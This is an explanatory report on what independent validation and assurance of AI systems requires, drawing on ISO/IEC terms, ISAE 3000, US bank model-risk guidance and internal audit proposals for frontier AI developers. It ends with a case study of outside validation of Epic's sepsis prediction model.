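# Formalising AI validation: what it would take for independent assurance of AI systems to become routine

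## What validation means and what it must establish

Validating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking, with evidence, that it is fit for a stated use in the conditions where people will use it. The companies that build AI systems mostly do this checking themselves, using methods and pass marks they choose. The people who depend on the result, such as a customer, an insurer or someone whose loan application a model rejected, usually cannot repeat the check. They need assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim they cannot check themselves.

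Before the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, investors in the United States had no standard way to verify companies' claims about their finances, according to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the advocacy group Fathom's set of interviews with people who assess AI systems for a living. Shared accounting standards came later, as did an oversight board for auditors, which followed the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. AI has few comparable standards or oversight bodies. Its vocabulary is also unsettled, although older standards define most of the terms. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that it is almost impossible to know what somebody means by an "AI audit", since a review of a company's governance and a test for biased outcomes are different jobs.

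### The terms, applied to a loan model

For example, a lender might buy a model that a software vendor has built to screen loan applications. The model estimates the probability that each applicant will default, and the lender declines anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off.

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, provides the general vocabulary for checks of this kind. It defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Someone who runs the loan model on 10,000 old applications and counts the defaulters it caught has tested it. The test produces a number but does not determine whether that number is good enough.

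An evaluation is a designed test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in her interview with Fathom that a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a score) is only a test, while an evaluator also defines the scope, chooses the methods, and analyses and reports the results. An evaluator of the loan model might build matched pairs of applications to find out whether it treats freelancers worse than salaried applicants with the same repayment record.

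Verification is checking that a system, or a company's practice, meets a stated specification or claim. If the vendor claims that the model ignores postcodes, a verifier can confirm or refute this by reading the code and the list of inputs. Validation is checking that the system suits its intended use. A model trained on salaried city borrowers, and built exactly to specification, can pass every verification and still be useless to a lender whose customers are farmers. ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming "truthfulness" and validation as confirming "plausibility" for a specific intended use. The notes to the definitions tie verification to events and results that already exist, and validation to an intended future use. A validator is therefore partly making a forecast, which is harder to defend than a finding of fact.

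An audit is a systematic examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. The auditor of the loan model might check the lender's records against its written rules that every refused applicant receives a reason and that a committee approves every change to the model. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. A certificate for the lender's management system concerns its governance and does not establish how the model treats applicants. Even a certificate for the model itself gives no legal guarantee, as ISO/IEC notes.

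Accreditation is formal recognition that a validator is competent to do its work. The validator is whoever performs the check, whether an internal unit, a company, a nonprofit or a government body. Shea Brown, who founded the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would build accreditation before anything else, because clients currently cannot tell which firms can do the job.

ISO and IEC have also been drafting a technical specification for AI, numbered 42119-3, but it is not yet a settled standard. Voting on the final draft of July 2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), closed that September, and the draft went back to the committee in October. In August 2026 the most recent version on sale from the American National Standards Institute was a second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The companion part on testing, 42119-2, was published in November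 2025 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

The 2025 draft is still useful on method, and covers three ways of examining an AI system that complement testing. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds, for example that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never raises the loan model's estimated risk of default. Simulation lets engineers try conditions that they could not easily create in reality. Evaluation, which the draft treats as separate from testing, includes statistical work such as calibration. If a loan model is calibrated, about 10 per cent of the applicants it gives a 10 per cent risk of default do default. The draft says only that "some" AI systems can be verified and "some" can be validated, and it prescribes no single approach for every system.

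### Who does the checking, and what outsiders cannot see

A test by the vendor of its own model is a first-party check, and so is a test by an outside consultant who acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control. A test by the lender before it buys the model is a second-party check, because the lender has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC also gives consumer-protection regulators as an example of second parties, since they represent users. It defines a third party as one that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the system. Writers on AI use the term more loosely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count government testing institutes as third parties. The looser meaning, a validator that neither makes nor buys the system, is more practical for AI.

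ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that the vendor pays can therefore be independent and still have a reason to please the vendor.

First-party checks have strengths. The vendor knows how it trained the model, holds the data and can test versions that outsiders will never see. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the value of this inside access, but they argue for outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They object that readers of a company's results cannot find out the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Several of the group work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they have an interest.

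Suppose the loan model is no better than the lender's old scorecard. The vendor compares the two on 20 independent samples of applications, and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the vendor publishes only a favourable comparison, an outsider who recomputes it will find every figure correct but won't see the unpublished runs that reveal the problem. Access to the finished product would let the outsider run new tests, but not learn what the vendor's own tests found.

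### The parties to an assurance engagement

Accountants have worked on this problem longer than anyone in AI. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for the profession, covers subjects other than past financial results in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), or ISAE 3000. An assurance engagement under this standard involves five roles.

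| Party | Role | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The lender, which decides with the model |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures that thing against the criteria | The vendor's data scientists, who calculate error and approval rates |
| Engaging party | Commissions the engagement | The lender, or a bank that plans to buy its loans |
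| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and issues a written conclusion | An independent assurance firm |
| Intended users | Rely on the conclusion | Investors in the loans, a consumer regulator |

One organisation can hold several roles. The lender might be responsible for the model, measure it and hire the practitioner, leaving the practitioner as the only independent party. In an attestation engagement, the practitioner checks measurements made by somebody else, while in a direct engagement the practitioner also does the measuring.

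Several of the IAASB's rules address omissions. Its definition of a misstatement includes them. The practitioner must request written confirmation that the other parties have handed over all the relevant information they know of, and must weigh evidence that contradicts the claim as well as evidence that supports it. If the client wants to restrict the work so tightly that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the practitioner must not accept it as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If the practitioner later cannot obtain the evidence, they must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. A dishonest lender can still sign a false confirmation, but hiding a bad result then breaches an obligation, which it does not when a vendor simply publishes its own tests.

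Few accountants can analyse how a credit model works, so the practitioner will often need a machine-learning specialist. The practitioner must then assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, and remains fully responsible for the conclusion. Following a project on external experts by the profession's ethics board, IAASB (2026) has amended the standard for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

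### Limited and reasonable assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the practitioner accepts. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion that the lender's statement about its model is correct in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether they found anything suggesting that the statement is materially wrong.

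For the loan model, a practitioner giving limited assurance might interview the lender's staff, compare approval rates from month to month and ask about any unusual changes. One giving reasonable assurance would have to understand the lender's internal controls over the figures, evaluate their design and confirm that they are in place. To rely on a control, such as the rule that every model change is recorded, the practitioner must also test whether it works. The practitioner might also recalculate approval rates from the original applications. The IAASB requires a limited assurance report to state that its level of assurance is substantially lower than that of a reasonable assurance engagement. A reader who misses that statement can easily conclude that there are no problems when the practitioner has only reported finding none.

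Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that this apparatus already answers most of what the AI field keeps trying to work out from scratch, including how to structure independence and what makes a report credible. His firm sells AI audits, and the argument favours people who already know the standard, but his point is fair. Brundage and colleagues instead propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The two positions are closer than they look, because Brown concedes that ISAE 3000 supplies no criteria for how an AI system should behave, and that accountants developed its concepts for subjects that do not keep changing. The standard allows a practitioner to reject a vague claim about safety but does not help anyone write a better one.

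### What a complete validation must establish

An independent practitioner's signature provides little assurance if the check behind it is incomplete. Together, ISO/IEC's definitions, ISAE 3000 and the proposals of Brundage and colleagues suggest that a complete validation must establish six things.

1. A stated use. "Screens personal loans of up to €10,000 in one country, with a loan officer reviewing every refusal" is a use that somebody can validate. "Assesses credit risk" is too vague. If the lender later removes the loan officer, it has a different system in a different use, and the old validation does not cover it.

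2. Criteria fixed beforehand. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the intended users can see them. Brown observes that nobody can audit the claim "the system is fair", whereas an auditor can check whether approval rates for different groups stay within a defined tolerance. Suppose the model approves 60 per cent of one group and 51 per cent of another. The ratio is 0.85, which passes if the floor is 0.80 and fails if it is 0.90. Whoever sets the floor after seeing the ratio is choosing the verdict.

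3. Evidence that the test measures the right property. The technical name is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. If the vendor scores the loan model by its agreement with past decisions of loan officers, the test measures imitation of loan officers. Whether applicants repay is another question.

4. Evidence that the results carry over to real conditions. The lender knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so a test on past borrowers covers none of those it used to refuse, and the model will have to judge such people too. Chance adds to the difficulty. If part of the system is a language model that reads applicants' bank statements, the same statement can produce different readings on different runs, and according to Brown the profession has no settled answer on how many outputs make a sufficient sample. Statistics gives a partial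 one: 300 independent runs without an error are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of about 1 per cent, and then only for cases like the ones in the sample.

5. The period for which the result holds. The vendor updates the model, interest rates rise, different people start to apply. Under ISAE 3000 the practitioner owes no further procedures after the date of the report. ISO/IEC has a term, surveillance, for repeating the checks so that a statement of conformity stays valid. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry their assumptions openly and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

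6. What the validator did not examine. Perhaps the validator never saw the training data, or never watched how loan officers use the score. An ISAE 3000 report must summarise the work done and, where appropriate, describe significant limitations inherent in the measurement. Without such an account the reader has no means of telling a clean result from an unasked question.

The criteria look like the weakest of the six at present. Chowdhury told Fathom that in every engagement she has to help the client define what "good" means. This fits the criteria to the client's circumstances, but it also means that no two firms' results are comparable and that the firm being examined helps set the pass mark. Fathom spoke to only a few practitioners, all of whom would gain from a larger market. Still, they were describing their own daily work, and they report that validators often cannot take criteria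 from any published standard.

### Five questions for any case

Checks on AI systems vary widely, from a bank's review of a credit model to an outside team's study of a chatbot. Comparing them requires asking the same questions about each: what claim the validator checks and against what criteria, who does the checking and who pays for it, what evidence supports the conclusion, and what happens if the result is bad.

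For the loan model, the claim might be that it predicts default at least as well as the old scorecard and keeps approval rates within a set tolerance. The criteria would be two thresholds that the lender wrote down in advance. The lender would pay an assurance firm to do the checking, which is the usual arrangement but an obvious reason to doubt the firm's independence. The evidence would come from running last year's applications through the model, though any such test lacks repayment outcomes for applicants who were refused.

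The standards give the least guidance on the last question. A practitioner under ISAE 3000 can issue an adverse conclusion, and a certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but neither ISAE 3000 nor ISO/IEC's vocabulary obliges the lender to stop using the model. That duty has to come from a law, a contract or the lender's own rules. Where none of them imposes it, the lender can keep using the model to refuse applicants after an adverse conclusion.

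## Banks: model validation as a routine duty

Large banks in the United States employ people whose ordinary job is to check their colleagues' models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It is bank supervisors' fullest description of that job. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with shorter and looser guidance.

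The 2011 definition of a model covers any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into numerical estimates. The inputs can be expert opinion, as long as the output is a number. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong outputs, or on sound outputs that a bank misuses.

The agencies cited only supervisory and industry experience over "the past several years" as their reason, without naming a particular loss or failed bank. In 2011 that period included the financial crisis, and some of their warnings fit it. They wrote that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, and that a credit model that lags behind changes in lending standards can cause costly decisions before anyone sees its performance slip. But the OCC had already issued guidance on validation in 2000, and the 2011 text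 extended it to the way banks build, use and govern models.

Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They need incentives to find fault, the competence to do so, and enough influence to make the bank act. Validation has three elements. Validators evaluate conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of the model's design and the evidence for it. They monitor the model while the bank uses it. They also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what later happened.

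### One credit model, from purchase to revalidation

Suppose the lender in the earlier loan example is a large US bank. It first enters the vendor's model in its inventory, a list of all the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The entry records the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions. It also records who is responsible for the model, when validators last examined it and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. If the bank adapts the model for car loans and the new version needs its own validation, that version gets its own entry.

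The bank then decides how closely to examine the model. The agencies do not prescribe risk tiers, but they expect rigour in proportion to risk, and tiers are a simple way to apply that principle. A model used to decide on $2 billion of personal loans would belong in the top tier of almost any scheme.

Staff who neither built the model nor use it then carry out an independent review. They examine the choice of variables, compare the method with alternatives and check whether the vendor's data are representative of the bank's own customers. They also make small changes to the inputs. If an extra $10 of monthly income moves an applicant's estimated risk of default from 4 to 9 per cent, the model is unstable.

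Suppose the reviewers find that the vendor's data contain few self-employed borrowers. Under the 2011 guidance, until a bank resolves a model's significant deficiencies, it should either not use the model or use it only under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, it should reject the model. Here the bank approves the model only for salaried applicants and sends everyone else to a loan officer.

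Once the model is in use, staff check that the data feeds are accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also track overrides, cases where loan officers reverse the model's decision. If the officers' decisions consistently turn out better, the model probably needs revision.

After a year the validators compare predicted with observed defaults. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

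| Score band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | 95% range | Observed defaults | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 28–52 | 43 | 1.1% |
| B | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 72–108 | 97 | 3.2% |
| C | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | 100–140 | 168 | 8.4% |
| D | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 100–140 | 171 | 17.1% |

The range shows how many defaults chance alone would usually produce if the prediction were right. For band C it is 120 ± 1.96 × √(2,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or 120 ± 20.8. Bands A and B pass because their observed defaults fall within the range, while those for C and D fall far outside it. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, since the observed rate rises from each band to the next, but it underestimates the risk of the weaker ones. If the bank's rule is to refuse anyone with a default risk above 15 per cent, it has been lending to a group whose average risk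 is above that limit.

The formula assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, which makes the true range wider, so the validators must work out whether a discrepancy comes from the model or the economy. If it comes from the model, the vendor or the bank recalibrates it, and the validators test the old and new versions side by side against actual repayments. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, a new validation after any material change, and preferably a full validation at fixed intervals.

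### How an employee can be independent

The bank that profits from a model also pays for its validation and employs the validators. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators to have no stake in whether a model passes, and suggested that banks tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and take findings to senior staff, and control staff should be able to restrict a model's use. Separate reporting lines help, but the agencies said they would judge independence by actions and outcomes. One sign that validators have influence is a record of models the bank changed because of their reviews.

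A bank's internal auditors also check that the model inventory is complete, that validations happen on time and that validators have the right incentives to report problems. They do not repeat the validations, and they report their findings to the board. Government examiners inspect the bank too, and at the largest banks some of them work on site, much like the evaluators now embedded in some AI companies. A validator under pressure to drop a finding can point out that an examiner may ask for the file.

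These protections have limits. Validators depend on developers for much of their information, and control staff can grant temporary exceptions to the usual procedures. The agencies also observed that a model's users rarely question results that favour them. But a bank has a strong reason to listen to its validators, because it loses money itself when a credit model is wrong.

### What changed in 2026

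SR 11-7 was guidance rather than law, and its force came largely from examiners. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered it effectively a rule.

The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), removes much of that force. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation, but drops the annual review and the instruction to reject a model whose flaws are too severe. A bank with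 an "urgent business need" may now use a model before validation if it pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers suitable controls. In the same month, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The larger change in the revision is to what happens to a bank that ignores the guidance. The agencies present the revision as a way to fit the work to each bank's risks, but the 2011 text already allowed for that. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* reports that supervision was weakening in other ways too. The OCC and FDIC had proposed making it harder for examiners to issue formal findings, and staff cuts had reduced the number of experienced examiners. Banks still have a financial reason to validate, but a validator in a dispute with a profitable department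 now has less outside support.

### Bought-in models and generative AI

Neither version of the guidance exempts a bank from validating a model whose code the vendor keeps secret. In 2011 the agencies told banks to obtain test results and evidence about the model's design from the vendor, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models. The bank should also track the model's performance on its own customers and plan for the possibility that the vendor withdraws it. This works reasonably well for a credit score, because the bank can vary the inputs and later count the defaults without seeing the code.

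Validation is harder with a language model that drafts letters or answers customers. Its text can vary from run to run, and often no later event shows whether an answer was right. The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some autonomy) on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls. Examiners kept asking about such systems despite the exclusion. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited people familiar with the examinations, who said supervisors were relying on existing frameworks, including the one for model risk.

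On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic systems. It grades each use mainly by the consequences of failure and by how much the system can do without human approval. For example, National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework fills a gap, because the April guidance would not count purely rule-based software as a model.

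According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if the system changes with its prompts or a vendor's updates. A bank may not know which AI company's model runs inside a product it has bought, but it remains accountable for the result. The OCC's framework, however, creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

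### Internal audit for frontier developers

Frontier developers could copy part of this structure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit under a chief audit executive who reports directly to the board. The paper builds on a 2024 article by Jonas Schuett and compares design options, but does not report on a trial.

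A developer would first have to decide what the unit examines. Model audits would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour and whether filters block harmful outputs. They give the most direct evidence, but it goes out of date quickly. System audits would cover access controls, logging, incident response and the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Governance audits would examine who can approve a release or override an objection. They are the cheapest, but can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk policies in 2017 but suffered a data breach because it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

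The second choice is who does the work. In-house auditors know the company and can see sensitive material safely, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent but needs access to secrets, and it has a conflict of interest if it also sells the developer advice. The paper favours an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists. Such arrangements can change over time, as they did at the British bank Monzo, which moved from a fully outsourced function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

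Timing is harder because major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, according to Gomez and colleagues, so an annual audit could miss three of them. They suggest annual reviews for governance, more frequent reviews for fast-changing risks, and automated monitoring where practical. A rapid review could take six to eight weeks but would give only limited assurance.

Finally, the developer must decide what auditors may see. Auditors can judge whether a control is well designed from policies and procedures alone, but they need interviews and incident records to find out whether it works. An audit of a model also requires technical material such as logs and test results. Developers can grant this access with limits. OpenAI, for instance, gave the evaluation organisation Apollo Research time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two of its models.

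### What transfers without a supervisor

A developer could adopt the inventory immediately. It would need to include unreleased models that staff already use, and list versions that behave differently as separate entries. The developer could also easily adopt written limits on use and a new check after every material change.

The proposal merges two jobs that banks try to keep apart. Gomez and colleagues have internal auditors assess dangerous capabilities, work that in a bank would belong largely to validators. The 2011 guidance allowed auditors to do some validation, but barred them from assessing the overall framework if they did. A developer that follows banking practice would need a validation team with the power to delay a release, and a separate audit team to check whether the validators use that power.

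Outcomes analysis applies only partly to AI. A developer can compare how often a filter is expected to catch harmful requests with how often it does, but it can't do this for catastrophes. There are no yearly counts to compare with a prediction, and a long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a more capable model. Developers have to use test results in place of outcomes, so the tests' construct validity is critical.

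Incentives also differ, because a bank bears much of the loss from a bad credit model, whereas the worst harms from a frontier model would fall mostly on people outside the company. The lack of a supervisor therefore matters more for AI companies than it would for banks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them choose who does the assessing.

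If a board releases a model despite its chief auditor's objection, the objection can stay inside the company. Outside specialists do not solve this if they report to the chief auditor. To prevent it, the developer would have to agree in advance that a regulator or an independent auditor will receive the findings, including those the board has overruled.

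## A hospital sepsis model: what outside validation found

Like a bank that buys a credit score, a hospital that buys a prediction model relies on something somebody else built, but it can later compare the model's scores with what happened to its own patients. Bank examiners expected banks to make this kind of comparison, but US hospitals had no such examiners. Hundreds were using the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent of its developer published a test of it.

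The sepsis model is part of Epic Systems' electronic health record software, which 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to Healthcare Innovation. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour without treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality. About every 15 minutes, the model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen.

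The first version, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression. This type of model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in its training data. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. By June 2021, Epic counted 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. In Epic's internal documents, and in results it had reported with some health systems, the model's area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of accuracy, was between 0.76 and 0.83.

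### The test at Michigan Medicine

External validation tests a model on patients other than those used to build it, and local validation tests it at the hospital that will rely on it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did both in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, testing a sepsis model at the University of Michigan's health system. Michigan held a licence for the model, so this was a second-party check in ISO/IEC's terms. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, chaired a committee that oversaw the health system's use of machine learning.

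The researchers analysed scores that the model had already produced for 27,697 adults during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a sepsis diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By that definition, 2,552 stays, about 7 per cent, involved sepsis.

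Two of their measures depend on the alert threshold, which at Michigan was a score of 6:

- Sensitivity = septic patients with an alert ÷ all septic patients
- Positive predictive value = septic patients with an alert ÷ all patients with an alert

The model produced alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. It identified 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33 per cent (843 ÷ 2,552). Its positive predictive value was 12 per cent (843 ÷ 6,971). The results per 1,000 hospital stays are as follows (some totals are off by one because of rounding):

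| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

A nurse who responded to every alerted patient would find sepsis in about one of eight. The 22 correct alerts per 1,000 stays overstate the benefit, because clinicians were already treating most of those patients. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, or about 5 per 1,000 stays. The model therefore flagged roughly 38 patients for each one whose treatment was late. Healthcare Innovation reports that if staff reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would need 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

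The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen septic patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(score with sepsis > score without) + ½ P(scores equal)

A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64, far below Epic's range. All these figures describe patients from 2018 and 2019 and a version of the model that Epic has since revised.

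### Why the model did worse than its developer had reported

Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. This makes a model look better than it is. If clinicians overlook a case of sepsis, nobody bills for it, and the model's failure to flag that patient never counts as an error. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh, the study's senior author, says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the disagreement is over the definition and timing of sepsis. A later study by other researchers, which Dutta and colleagues cite, defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

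Dutta and colleagues showed how much the definition of sepsis matters by judging the same scores, from the second version of Epic's model for 198,494 hospital encounters, against three established definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, and 0.94 under the one used for US hospital quality reporting. A vendor who could choose the definition after seeing these results could raise the reported AUC by 0.09 without changing the model.

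Hospitals also differ in their patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, researchers there and at two other universities examined the first version across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. They found that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Large teaching hospitals such as Michigan's tend to have such patients.

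The most serious fault is that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which a patient usually gets because a doctor already suspects infection. Statisticians call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the data used to predict it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians had recognised the problem.

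| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on scores from before clinicians acted. In 85 per cent of the septic stays, clinicians had ordered something before the patient met the formal definition, so even the usual practice of counting every score up to that point credited the model for predictions made after clinicians had acted. The early scores were also based on less data, because clinicians had ordered fewer tests by then, and this may explain part of the drop in performance. But hospitals buy an early-warning model for use in that early period. Even if correctly calculated, the figure of 0.87 would have poor construct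 validity as a measure of early warning.

### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic objected that the Michigan analysis ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It told Fierce Healthcare that a threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while a higher threshold would give ward staff fewer false alarms. In a statement quoted in Jercich's report *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic called the threshold a "hypothetical configuration". But Michigan used that threshold for its alerts, and Kamran and colleagues note that it fell within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Changing the threshold also would not change the AUC.

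Epic had better points. It said customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy measurements, so the model was less secret than the researchers implied. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An inaccurate alert can still save lives if it prompts staff to re-examine patients. But studies that compare deaths before and after an alert system is introduced are weak evidence, because staff who are watching for sepsis also record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases.

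The second version, from 2022, was largely a response to the criticism. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's, between 2023 and 2025 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. This time, the results were consistent with Epic's own figures for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86.

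False alarms remain common. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the septic patients in the analysis. Positive predictive value was then 13 per cent at Michigan and between 20 and 26 per cent elsewhere. The formula behind this drop is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

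where specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert, and prevalence is the share of all patients who have it. At Michigan, with a prevalence of 4.1 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent, 1,000 encounters produce about 25 correct alerts and 165 false ones. Sepsis is rare enough that a modest error rate among everyone else swamps the true cases.

The 60 per cent sensitivity also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, and excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all septic patients at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there to about 42 per cent.

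Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test on the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and concluded that leakage was no longer a significant problem. Their results support this conclusion for antibiotics and blood cultures. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a companion measure of precision rose. The new version is clearly better, but it is still uncertain how much earlier than a good doctor it detects sepsis. Neither 2026 study measured whether it reduces deaths.

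### What is now routine, and what is still optional

Both 2026 studies follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting how researchers developed or tested a prediction model. The researchers had to state, among other things, who the patients were and how they defined sepsis. That information would have exposed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The guideline sets no minimum standard for a model's performance, so a paper can comply with it fully and still report a useless model.

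Mass General Brigham's study is a good example of local validation. The hospital trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023, then ran it for nearly six months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment. In the other study, the model was already live at the four sites, and its alerts may have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis.

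There is a strong case for every hospital to validate the model locally, because the right alert threshold varies between hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its septic patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Yet Wong, Currey and colleagues report that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial that accompanied the 2021 study, Habib, Lin and Grant urged health systems to support data scientists who could do this work, and warned that more complex models might be impossible to check locally.

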